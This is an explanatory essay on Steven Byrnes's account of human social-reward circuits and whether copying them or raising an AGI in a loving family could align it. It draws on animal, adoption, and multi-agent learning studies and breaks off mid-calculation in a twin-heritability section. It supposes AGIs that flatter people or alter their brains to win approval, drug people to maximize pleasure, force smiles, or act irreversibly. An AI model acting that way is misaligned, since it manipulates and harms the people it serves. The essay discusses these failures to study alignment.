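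Readers of *Social drives 1*, a 2025 follow-up, have raised cases that fit badly on a single scale from friend to enemy. A close friend's success can hurt more than a stranger's if it is in something you want to be good at. A soldier can feel real compassion for a wounded opponent and still want to defeat him. In comments on the sequel, *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy as they think about different aspects of that person. He guesses that two groups of neurons inhibit each other, as happens with hunger and fullness, though he says these neurons are "not yet known to science". The switching explanation might be right, but it would be hard to disprove by watching how people behave, because almost any mixture of feelings could pass for rapid switching.

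*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to the friend setting and whether the other person is thinking about Phoebe:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Phoebe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: she wants the friend to be happy | *Approval Reward*: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
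| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: she wants the enemy to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: she wants to pick a fight |

There is no separate circuit for each column. Approval Reward arises because, when Zoe talks to Phoebe, Phoebe's social attention reflex may go off once a second or more, and Zoe is probably also thinking about Phoebe. Phoebe is therefore most sensitive to Zoe's pleasure when it is likely to be pleasure with Phoebe, and she learns to want more of it. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives eye contact as its starting example.

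Byrnes traces status-seeking, pride and much of people's respect for norms to this reward. He used to think that people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from anyone with whom an interaction feels important. His nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration, but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolized him.

His confidence falls as the account gets closer to actual motives:

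| Part | What is innate | What is learned | Byrnes's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectors for other people | The response to faces, voices, gait and touch | Nothing | "Rock-solid" |
| Short-term predictors | Which reaction each one predicts | Which concepts go with that reaction | "Rock-solid" |
| Control of attention and learning rates | When attention shifts and when learning stops | The concepts of feelings | Feels "pretty good" about it |
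| Reading another person's feelings | The gate | Which looks, words and events suggest which feelings | Feels "pretty good" about it, though it is newer |
| Sympathy and Approval Reward | How friend setting, arousal and apparent pleasure combine | Who is a friend, who matters and what pleases them | Speculative, and "oversimplified at best" |

Unfortunately, the last row is the one that a designer of AGI would most like to copy.

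### One circuit, two characters

In Byrnes's experience, people with plenty of compassion often don't have a strong wish for approval, and vice versa, even though he attributes both to a single circuit. He explains this by the situations that trigger the circuit. Someone whose circuit is triggered mostly when other people are thinking about her will come to want their approval, while someone whose circuit is triggered mostly when they are busy with something else will come to want them to be happy.

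In Byrnes's example, Phoebe hardly reacts to a person at the edge of her vision or a voice in the distance, but she reacts reliably when someone catches her eye or comes over to talk. She ends up caring a lot about being liked and rather less about how people are doing. Byrnes thinks many autistic people show the reverse pattern, responding readily to people nearby but finding eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He thinks they therefore have a weak desire for admiration but fairly typical compassion. He also guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers lean towards seeking status, though he hasn't checked.

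But a circuit could go off rarely in some situation either because the situation seldom comes up, which depends on upbringing, or because it comes up often but produces little response, which depends on innate drives. Both of Byrnes's examples start from how strongly a person responds. The toy agent's update rule shows why a designer should care about the difference.

This time the two features are whether a friend is pleased and whether the friend is pleased with Phoebe in particular. Suppose her circuit gives a reward of 1 whenever a friend is pleased, whatever the reason, but she grows up among people who show pleasure only when they are pleased with her. The two features always appear together, so both weights settle at 0.5, as they did for welfare and smiles. She then values a friend's good news half as much as a friend's praise.

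Then she leaves home and sees friends delighted by things that have nothing to do with her. The first time, she predicts 0.5 and receives 1. After ten such occasions, the weight on a friend's pleasure has risen to about 0.83. If she keeps seeing friends pleased with her and friends pleased by other things, that weight approaches 1, the weight on praise approaches 0, and her special interest in praise disappears.

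If Phoebe instead has the temperament that Byrnes describes, her reward is 1 when a friend is pleased with her and only 0.2 when the friend is pleased about something else. After the same childhood, she has the same weights as the first Phoebe, 0.5 and 0.5. But when this Phoebe leaves home, her weights move toward 0.2 and 0.8. The mix of company she meets affects how fast they get there but not where they end up, as long as she encounters both kinds of pleasure and keeps learning.

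Byrnes doesn't present his account this way, and a real childhood would also affect whom Phoebe notices and what company she chooses later. Still, the arithmetic suggests that upbringing has a lasting effect on the balance mainly when something preserves that effect. For example, her learning might slow down, or she might keep seeking out people like those she grew up with.

Byrnes generally explains personality differences between adults of the same culture by the strength of their innate drives rather than by their childhoods. His main reason is research on heritability, though he attaches a number of caveats. That research compares people who nearly all had plenty of experience, as children, of being talked to and of seeing other people happy or sad about something else.

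An AGI's training could be far more lopsided than a human childhood. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* points out that an AGI could get Sympathy Reward from watching videos, but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is judging it. An AGI trained by answering requests and being thanked would get mostly Approval Reward. Two AGIs with identical code could therefore finish training with quite different motives, so human heritability is a poor guide to how much a designer could change through the training environment.

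### Lonely mice

Nobody has yet found Byrnes's circuit in a brain, but neuroscientists have mapped another social drive in some detail. Liu, Rahman and colleagues from Catherine Dulac's laboratory studied why isolation is unpleasant for mice (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, 2025). They kept adult female siblings that had shared a cage alone for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes.

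The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together afterwards, though this effect levelled off after about five days alone. An hour of company satisfied the need built up over five days. The researchers found this rebound in all six strains they tested, but it was weak in two and much stronger in one, FVB/NJ. FVB mice go blind, so the researchers also tested a version of the strain that can see. It behaved in much the same way, which suggests that other genetic differences explain the stronger rebound.

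The team then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. Some neurons were active while a mouse was alone and became inactive when a companion arrived. Others did the opposite. When the team used light to switch on the first group in ten mice that already had company, the mice sought more company. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light switched these neurons on, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. Switching the neurons off in isolated mice made the mice less eager for company.

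Switching on the reunion neurons also made isolated mice less eager for company, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened. Most of these neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so they could signal that the mouse has had enough company. But switching them off during a reunion didn't prolong the rebound, perhaps because the method missed some of them or because the brain has other ways of registering that the mouse has had enough.

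Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider for three days were about as eager for contact as mice that had lived alone. They needed touch to satisfy this drive. Isolated FVB mice that ran thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth wanted less company afterwards, whereas a bare tunnel made no difference. In neural recordings, the cloth inhibited more than 90% of 15 isolation neurons and excited about 35% of 27 reunion neurons.

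These results support the general kind of mechanism Byrnes proposes. A social motive can have its own cells in the hypothalamus, and its strength can vary with an animal's genes. The sensory signal it relies on can also be crude enough that a piece of cloth partly substitutes for a sister. An engineer would recognize this as a weakness in the reward function, since the mouse gets some of the relief without the company.

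The mouse study provides much less evidence about compassion, because no mouse in it had to register how another mouse felt, and Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit. He lists loneliness among the drives he doesn't see as useful for aligning an AGI. His first guess for the location of the social attention reflex was the medial preoptic area, but the isolation neurons there stay active for hours, while the reflex should be over in a fraction of a second. The mice had also grown up with company, so the study can't show how the circuit would have developed without company.

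Two rat studies that Byrnes cites come closer to compassion. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats would choose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats would free a trapped rat, but only if they felt friendly towards it. Byrnes accepts that neither result requires his circuit. For example, a happy rat might squeak in a particular way that other rats find rewarding. He has seen no evidence for or against rats going out of their way to spite one another. To test his own account, he suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination, one of which should be the social attention reflex.

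### Are human values out of the genome's reach?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He agrees that genes could build a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places. But they couldn't build one for the thought that someone has higher status than you, because that thought has no predictable place in the brain. Turner takes this as strong evidence that the innate machinery is relatively simple and that human values and biases arise from it indirectly. If he is right, a designer would find fewer ready-made values to copy from human nature and would have to rely more on learning.

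Byrnes accepts the premise, which is why he needed such an indirect circuit. The circuit is also his answer to the conclusion. Genes don't need to specify where the concept of sadness will be. They can supply a signal that is correct at certain moments, let a predictor learn only at those moments, and use the predictor's output at other times.

Turner's example of status shows how much experience can fill in. Nothing in Byrnes's circuit detects Phoebe's belief that her boss outranks her. But arousal could be a rough substitute, because it starts as an innate reaction to things such as height, and people who turn out to have power over her life later trigger it too. Whether this counts as access to the concept of status depends partly on what "access" means.

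Researchers disagree more substantially about how much machinery is innate. *The heritability of human values*, a critique based on behaviour genetics, criticizes Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope for denying that human values are an "incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded" set of drives. Byrnes expects people to have dozens of innate drives, each with its own peculiarities. In a comment on the critique, he adds that the innate reward function changes over a person's life through development, not learning, as when sex drive rises at puberty. Anyone copying human drives would then have to decide when each one should switch on.

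The mouse study slightly favours Byrnes's view, since even the wish for company involves two specialized types of neuron. But a wish for company is much simpler than a sense of justice, and Turner could reasonably answer that it is the sort of simple drive he had in mind.

### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would try to give an AGI something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. The obvious method is to fix the friend setting so that it is always positive. He thinks sympathy for victims would still give the AGI enough reason to stop bullies. He also sees no use in giving it a drive to be feared, which he considers a separate source of status-seeking.

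Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, recommend the same general policy of copying the brain's useful properties and avoiding its known faults. They warn that even an exact copy could behave in unintended ways if given different inputs, noting that identical twins can lead very different lives.

Removing an emotion from an AGI might keep it from recognizing that emotion in people. Phoebe recognizes Zoe's disappointment with a predictor trained on her own disappointments, and an AGI that had never felt spite would have nothing to train a spite predictor on. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to include such emotions at very low strength, or only during training. Alternatively, they could let the AGI learn about emotions by observing people, and then find and label the relevant concepts inside it.

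The enemy setting may also help human societies enforce their rules. A reader of *Social drives 2* asked how people could have started punishing rule-breakers to win approval before anyone knew that doing so would win it. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary quarrels. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice gets angry. People notice that anger at someone usually means disliking what that person is doing. They can then get angry at a liar to show their friends how much they value honesty. An AGI that regarded nobody as an enemy would lack the original anger, although it could presumably learn the custom from people who already had it.

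The rewards that Byrnes would keep have side effects too. If Zoe's unhappiness makes Phoebe feel bad, Phoebe can help her, but she can also look away, persuade herself that Zoe is fine, or decide that Zoe was never much of a friend. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they avoid one. Part of his explanation is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as someone others would call compassionate. Sympathy can also go to the wrong things. For example, an AGI that worried about the welfare of teddy bears would waste resources on them.

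The larger danger is an AGI whose sympathy works too well. If it cared only about how pleased people felt, it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would restrain it, since in people this reward leads to respect for others' wishes and pride in following norms. But an AGI that wants approval could also flatter people or, if powerful enough, alter their brains so that they admired it more. He thinks pride in honesty can survive even when a lie could not be caught, but only in the right kind of setup.

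The outcome therefore depends on the balance between the two rewards. Byrnes argues that a workable strength for Sympathy Reward should exist, because at almost zero it would do nothing and at the other extreme it would overwhelm every other motive. The machine's behaviour must then change somewhere between the extremes, but it doesn't follow that any strength in between is safe. He admits that nobody knows what the right strength would be. The same circuit can also produce different motives in different company, as in Phoebe's case, so a strength that worked well in one training environment might work badly in another.

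## Can a good upbringing work without the right drives?

Parents can raise kind children without knowing how sympathy works in the brain. Newcomers to AI safety therefore often ask why designers couldn't skip the neuroscience and raise an AGI in a loving human family that sets a few firm limits.

The idea still has supporters. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review of computer scientist De Kai's book *Raising AI*, describes how its author took an AI safety course and came to feel that AI was more like a child to raise than an enemy to contain.

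### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, had heard the suggestion often enough by 2008 to write a reply, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a science-fiction show he knew only by hearsay, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can fly through asteroids. They pry a lever off the ship's bridge and take it home, and then their own ship can fly through asteroids too.

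Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the innate machinery that parenting depends on because it is hidden and nearly every child has it. Parents' behavior is visible and differs from home to home, so it seems to be the whole explanation when one child turns out kinder than another.

His main argument comes from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat in response to cold needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its fur. Similarly, a child who becomes kind because her parents were kind must have some inborn mechanism that produces this response. The response need not be imitation. For example, children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, which has a full grammar that the mixture lacked.

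In an essay that Byrnes quotes with approval, Yudkowsky concludes that programmers who don't know how to make an AI nice outright certainly don't know how to make one that becomes nice if its parents are loving. A machine that only wanted to maximize the number of paperclips would still want that after a happy childhood. Byrnes makes the same point with the example of a rock, which wouldn't become nice if it were raised in a loving family.

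However, one step in the argument doesn't apply to a brain-like AGI. Yudkowsky says unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on upbringing. The equivalent claim is true of fur, which genes can build whatever the weather. But nobody can directly program niceness towards people into a machine that learns from scratch, so all its values will depend on experience to some extent.

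The machinery may also be simpler than Yudkowsky suggests. He imagines programmers writing out a child's emotional responses line by line, and he refers readers to Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides, who think the mind has much more specialized machinery than Byrnes does. The toy agent learned to value smiles with only a reward and a one-line learning rule, though the reward was still necessary. When the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky agreed that it would, but added that programmers would have determined how.

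A brain-like AGI with the wrong drives might seem well brought up for a while. Suppose the toy agent's only reward is 1 for receiving a paperclip, and its parents give it one whenever it makes somebody smile. Smiles come to predict the reward, so their weight rises towards 1 and the agent goes out of its way to make people smile. Then it leaves home, and strangers smile without giving it anything. After ten of these smiles, the weight has fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The parents could teach the agent to please people only by rewarding it with something it already wanted.

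### Installing the drives first

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly proposed a better-informed version of the family plan in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They would give the machine drives modelled on human ones before raising it among people. They use "neuromorphic" to mean an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human thought, which is close to Byrnes's "brain-like".

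They think drives that promote social interaction could lead a machine to interact with people, which it may need to do to develop its intelligence. The same drives would give designers a starting point for making it friendly. These drives would operate before the machine had concepts or language, like those in Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Byrnes finds the paper quite reasonable. He guesses that a loving family would probably work for a machine with the right drives, though he doubts that one is necessary.

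One of the four authors has since decided that this approach is inadequate. He thinks human social instincts are so hard to reverse-engineer that designers probably won't manage to copy them. He also argues that copying them wouldn't be enough, because people behave well only within a particular kind of society, which an AGI wouldn't share. Many people who took part in slavery and genocide had ordinary social instincts.

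*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a related worry of Byrnes's as a debate between an imagined pessimist and optimist. The pessimist suspects that the wish for approval keeps people honest only because others are powerful enough to catch and shame them, so an AGI far more powerful than its family would have no such reason to be honest. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither is likely to catch them lying. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time.

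If Yudkowsky and Jilk's group are right that upbringing works only with suitable innate drives, individuals with different drives should turn out differently even after the same upbringing. Researchers have made roughly this comparison in animals, children and artificial agents.

### Wolves and dogs raised by hand

In the early 2000s, researchers in Budapest took wolf and dog pups from their mothers within days of birth and had human caregivers raise them, keeping them close day and night. When the pups were four months old, József Topál and colleagues gave them a test similar to the Strange Situation, which psychologists use to study infants' attachment to their parents. The caregiver and a stranger took turns entering and leaving an unfamiliar room where the pup was. The dogs clearly preferred their caregivers, but the wolves treated the two people much more alike.

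In a larger 2021 study, Hannah Salomons and colleagues at Duke University compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, all between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had more human company. People fed them by hand and slept beside them from soon after birth, while most of the dogs stayed with their mothers and littermates. But the dogs were about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger. In one test, an experimenter hid food in one of two bowls and pointed to the right one. Of 31 dogs, 17 chose correctly more often than chance would explain, but none of 26 wolves did. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so the wolves weren't simply slower learners.

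Wolves can form attachments to people, however, according to a 2022 study by Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues at Stockholm University. The researchers raised ten wolves and twelve dogs by hand under the same conditions from the age of ten days, then gave them a version of the Strange Situation at 23 weeks. The wolves distinguished a familiar person from a stranger as well as the dogs did, and they sought more contact with the familiar person. Some of the wolves also paced when alone with the stranger and stopped when the familiar person came back, whereas the dogs hardly paced.

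The Stockholm and Budapest studies each tested a small number of wolves, at different ages and with different procedures, so either one may be misleading about wolves in general. Together with the Duke study, they suggest that upbringing can attach a wolf to the people who raised it but doesn't make it friendly to other people. The same pattern would be worrying in an AGI, because most of the people it met would not be the ones who raised it.

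Wolves also have strong social drives. They live in families, and a hand-raised pup's attachment to its caregiver may be one that evolved for other wolves. A wolf in a human home is therefore a better model of an AGI whose social drives differ somewhat from ours than of one with no social drives. Comparing wolves with dogs can't show which innate difference matters, because they differ in fearfulness and speed of development as well as in how much they enjoy company.

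### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his group in Novosibirsk began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing parents only by how they reacted to people. To test this, an experimenter offered each young fox food while trying to stroke it. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, wrote in 1999 that usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females became parents. The staff didn't train the foxes and gave them only brief, timed contact with people, so that tameness would reflect their genes as far as possible.

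By the sixth generation, some fox pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters as dog puppies do. Trut's group called these foxes the "elite". They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and between 70% and 80% by the time she wrote, though life on the farm had stayed much the same.

A tame mother might still pass on tameness through her behavior or her hormones during pregnancy. To test this, Trut's group swapped newborn pups between mothers that reacted differently to people, and transplanted embryos from one mother to another. The pups tended to take after their genetic mothers. Trut estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how defensively the foxes reacted to an experimenter, so other influences could account for much of it.

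Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the original foxes came from a population that Canadian fur farmers had already been breeding for decades, partly for tameness. The Novosibirsk group therefore didn't start with wild animals, and its progress may be poor evidence of how fast wild foxes would change. This criticism is less of a problem for the comparison between foxes on the same farm.

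Breeding also seems to have changed what the foxes could learn from experience. Ordinary farm foxes start fearing new things at about six weeks old, but the tame ones start at nine weeks or later, so they have longer to get used to people. An innate change can therefore work partly by giving upbringing more time to have an effect. The foxes' tameness doesn't show that they were kind, because Belyaev selected foxes that enjoyed human company, and nobody tested whether they cared how the humans were feeling.

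### Inherited risk and a mother's praise

Most parents give their children both genes and an upbringing, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Adoption studies avoid this problem. Hyde and colleagues (2016), in *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*, studied 561 adopted children, half of whom had joined their adoptive families within two days of birth. They looked at early signs of callousness, such as a lack of guilt after misbehaving, which can predict serious antisocial behavior later. Twin studies, such as *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020), have found that these traits are strongly heritable.

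Hyde's group estimated each child's inherited risk by asking birth mothers about their history of severe antisocial behavior. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed them with their adoptive mothers during a three-minute toy clean-up and counted remarks such as "good job". They had these recordings for only one group of 334 families. The adoptive mothers later answered questions about their children's behavior at 27 months.

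Both inherited risk and praise predicted how callous a child was. Children whose birth mothers were one standard deviation higher in antisocial behavior scored about 0.16 standard deviations higher on callousness, while those whose adoptive mothers were one standard deviation higher in praise scored about 0.19 lower. However, the effect of the birth mother's antisocial behavior was 0.24 among children who received little praise and only 0.01 among those who received a lot.

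*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour* (Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues, 2016) examined temperament in the same families. Fearless birth mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months and callous at 27 months. Highly positive adoptive mothers weakened this link too, according to the review *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*. Perhaps a child who is hard to frighten takes little notice of a scolding but still enjoys praise, so a parent who relies on praise is using a drive the child has. The study didn't test this explanation, and because it used the same children, it doesn't independently confirm Hyde's result. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on early conduct problems, describes a separate twin study with a very similar pattern in older children.

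These findings show that a good upbringing can make up for some variation within the human range, but an AGI could fall far outside that range. The findings don't show that love can replace a missing drive. "Good job" can only influence a toddler who likes being told she has done well. The children at risk were ordinary toddlers, few of whom had serious behavior problems, and they probably differed from the others in how strong their social drives were, not in whether they had any.

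The study observed mothers' behavior during only three minutes of tidying up, and a mother who praises her child a lot may also describe the child more favorably. The adoptive families were mostly well off, so the study compared good homes with better ones. Birth mothers also provide the environment in the womb, and researchers can't swap embryos between human mothers as Trut did with foxes. Studies of children conceived by IVF can sometimes separate the effects of genes and the womb, and *Annual Research Review* reports that they found no evidence that smoking in pregnancy causes conduct problems. This makes prenatal smoking a less likely alternative explanation, but there are others.

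The children also influenced their upbringing. In the same group of families, parents' harshness when a child was 27 months old predicted the child's callousness at 54 months, and a child's callousness predicted later harshness from the parents. A child with a difficult temperament can end up with a harsher upbringing than an easy child would get from the same parents. An AGI's drives could similarly affect how its teachers treat it, even if its designers planned to raise every machine identically.

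### Agents that feel each other's hunger

Programmers can change one part of an agent's reward and keep everything else the same, which allows a cleaner comparison than adoption studies or fox-breeding experiments do. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) bases its setup on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One artificial agent, the possessor, has an unlimited supply of food. At each step it can eat or pass food to its partner, which can't do anything for itself. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step and stays there until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

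The possessor earns reward by bringing its body closer to balance, as in the sodium model. Its drive, the measure of imbalance, is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, so eating when hungry earns about 2.95. In the version with *coupling*, half of the partner's drive is added to its own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Feeding a hungry partner now earns the possessor about 1.5. If both are hungry, it gains more by eating first.

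The researchers trained four versions of the possessor, 20 times each: one that could see its partner's energy, one whose drive was coupled to the partner's, one with both features and one with neither. The two versions without coupling hardly ever learned to share, even when the possessor could see that its partner was starving. Both versions with coupling learned to keep the two agents fed, but the one that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, while the one that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

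These results support the view that knowing another's needs doesn't create a reason to meet them. But the uncoupled agents were almost guaranteed to fail in this environment, because passing food never improves the possessor's own energy. A possessor that is already full also loses nothing when the episode ends, since it has no further reward to gain.

A later environment gave selfish agents more of a chance to learn to cooperate. Two agents moved freely around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. A habit of rescuing each other could have benefited both, but agents without coupling didn't learn it. More capable agents might learn it, especially if they could bargain or remember who had helped them, so the experiments don't show that selfish agents never cooperate.

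The possessors in these experiments could read their partners' energy directly, which no person can do. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) replaced this direct access with a kind of facial expression, five numbers that each agent could see and that a fixed formula, identical in both agents, computed from the other's energy. The possessor trained a decoder on its own expressions and energy, then used it to estimate its partner's energy. Byrnes's proposed circuit for reading feelings also learns from a person's own feelings first.

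The researchers tested this in a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other. A partner that started at the ideal energy level and never received food would starve after about 333 steps. The averages below show how long both agents survived. Where there are two figures, each is for a different form in which the possessor received the partner's expression.

| What the possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
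| --- | --- | --- |
| Information about the partner, no coupling | 356 or 342 steps | 368 or 295 steps |
| Coupling, no separate information | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Both | 2,625 or 2,812 steps | 1,125 or 1,182 steps |

Without coupling, the partner survived about as long as it would have with no help at all. Coupling worked much better in the last row, where the decoder had been trained. A possessor with an untrained decoder has a drive to help but misreads what its partner needs. Even so, these possessors kept their partners alive far longer than the uncoupled ones did. This didn't happen in the simpler food-sharing task, and Yoshida and Man don't yet know why it happened here.

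Decoding was easy because both agents expressed hunger identically. An AGI without a human body couldn't learn what human facial expressions mean from its own expressions, so it would have to learn this from experience with people. The possessor also could change its partner's expression only by feeding it. If it had been able to make its partner look contented without feeding it, the same coupled drive might have rewarded it for doing so, as with the agent that learned to force people to smile.

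### When the social reward itself can evolve

Yoshida and Man chose the strength of the coupling themselves. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, left this to simulated evolution. Their agents learned to play a game during their lifetimes, while the social part of their reward changed only between generations. This part was a small neural network that took in how much reward each player had recently received and produced an extra reward, positive or negative. This setup comes close to Byrnes's division between innate drives and learning within a lifetime.

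In one game, Cleanup, five players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player is better off if someone else does it. In the other, Harvest, apples grow back only if there are other apples nearby, and greedy players soon strip the field. Agents with no social reward collected almost no apples in Cleanup and about 400 in total in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.

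Adding a social reward didn't solve the problem by itself. The outcome in Cleanup depended on how the social reward evolved and on whom the agents played with:

| Social reward | Fellow players | Result in Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random | Practically no apples |
| None | Similarly cooperative | No better |
| Each agent has its own, which evolves by that agent's success | Random | No better |
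| Each agent has its own, which evolves by that agent's success | Similarly cooperative | Very good |
| All five share one, which evolves by the group's success | Random | Very good |

In this part of the experiment, evolution favored selfishness when each agent had its own social reward and played with random others. An agent that enjoyed other players' success would clean the water while the rest ate the apples, and so leave fewer descendants. Matching cooperative agents with one another removed this disadvantage, but it didn't help agents without a social reward. The matching also affected which social rewards evolved, so the table doesn't show what a fixed set of drives would lead to with different partners.

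The shared reward worked without anyone choosing which agents to group together, because evolution selected it by how many apples the whole group collected. A designer could do something similar by testing versions of a proposed drive on groups of machines and keeping those that made the group do well. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a simpler method, in which programmers reward each agent partly for its own success and partly for the group's average. Both methods require someone to decide what counts as the group doing well. Human welfare is much harder to measure than apples collected, and Wang and colleagues also let every agent see the others' rewards perfectly.

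Even with such a clear goal, the two games produced different social rewards. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to enjoy other players' success. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated reward that also discouraged players from taking too much. The researchers didn't move agents from one game to the other, but a Cleanup agent might do badly in Harvest because enjoying the sight of others picking apples would give it no reason to leave any on the trees.

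## Why the effects of an upbringing can fade

Every child eventually moves to a new environment, whereas the apple-picking agents were never moved from one game to the other. Parents often succeed in shaping how their children behave at home. But after the children grow up and spend years in a distant city, they find that other habits and beliefs suit them better, whether their parents like it or not.

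In January 2026, Byrnes added an argument based on this comparison to his series about brain-like AGI. Reinforcement learning researchers are used to choosing everything their agent encounters. With a brain-like AGI, they could choose only the childhood environment, because sooner or later the AGI would act in the real world and keep learning there. Over time it would settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting its drives rewarded in that world, and its childhood would stop mattering. Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, designers who want an AGI to stay aligned for a long time should mostly ignore its childhood environment.

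The argument that the effects of an upbringing can fade assumes that the AGI's value function keeps learning. An AGI could learn new facts every day while its values stayed as they were at the end of its upbringing.

Its experience also has to be broad enough to contradict what it learned in childhood. The agent that overvalued smiles would never have stopped if it hadn't met someone who was forced to smile.

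Finally, the AGI needs time to correct itself before it does something irreversible. At the toy agents' learning rate of 0.1, each relevant experience removes a tenth of the error remaining from childhood. About half the error is gone after seven such experiences and 99% after 44. A fast-thinking machine might get through 44 conversations very quickly, but it might also make a drastic decision after the third.

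Byrnes himself calls the argument oversimplified, partly because he expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly. The argument should also worry anyone who doubts their reward function, since the effects of a good upbringing would fade as surely as those of a bad one. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a resulting dilemma. If designers lock in certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they rule out moral growth and build an AGI that may cope badly with a changing world. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will eventually want. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but he leans towards not locking values in and points out that human societies already live that way.

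### Why parents have so little control

The argument about AGI grew out of an earlier one about people. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes argues that adult personality depends a good deal on genes and, within the ordinary range of homes, very little on parenting. He also argues that people acquire their goals through reinforcement learning. These beliefs can seem incompatible, because if people learn from rewards and parents hand out the rewards, one might expect parents to be able to produce whatever kind of adult they like.

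Byrnes replies that parents don't control the rewards that matter. Suppose a child enjoys thinking defiant thoughts. The enjoyment comes at the exact moment of each thought, which might be 3,000 times a day. Parents praise the child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing because they can't see what the child is thinking. The child may not even like being praised.

This part of the argument applies less well to AGI. Programmers would write the machine's reward function, record everything it did and perhaps read some of its thoughts, so they could have far more influence over its childhood than any parent has.

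Byrnes also argues that people aren't stuck with the ways they learned in childhood, though some things do persist, such as regional accents and certain phobias. Adults move, change jobs, fall in love and make new friends, and along the way they try many ways of living. They tend to keep the ones they find most appealing, including some that their parents hid from them or made unattractive.

As evidence, Byrnes mentions how quickly whole societies change. Most Americans once opposed gay marriage and most now accept it, and nearly everyone has acquired a mobile phone. The phones are weak evidence, since a person can buy one without changing her values. Opinion on gay marriage is better evidence, because many people who changed their minds had grown up with the old view. Byrnes also notes that some people have quite different personalities with their families and with their friends, as you'd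 expect if they had learned what was rewarding with each group. But most of his case rests on studies of twins and adopted children.

### A calculation with twins

Brothers and sisters may resemble each other because they share genes or because they share a home. To separate the two, researchers compare identical twins, who have almost exactly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The usual model divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1:

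- A is the share due to genes whose effects simply add up.
- C is the share due to the common environment, meaning anything that makes children raised together more alike.
- E is everything else. It includes accidents and friendships that only one twin had, and also errors of measurement, as *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins in each pair always matched, and a correlation of 0 that they were no more alike than strangers. The model predicts:

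identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = ½A + C

Subtracting one line from the other gives A = 2 × (identical − fraternal). Then C = 2 × fraternal − identical, and E = 1 − identical.

*Heritability: Five Battles* (2025), Byrnes's long discussion of this research, includes some figures for neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset. In a large study by Deborah Finkel and Matt McGue, identical twins had correlations between 0.42 and 0.49. Ordinary siblings, who are as closely related as fraternal twins, had correlations between 0.07 and 0.14. The figures in those ranges most favourable to the shared home are 0.42 and 0.14:

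A = 2 × (0.42 − 0.14) = 0.56

C = 2 × 0.14 − 0.42 = −0.14

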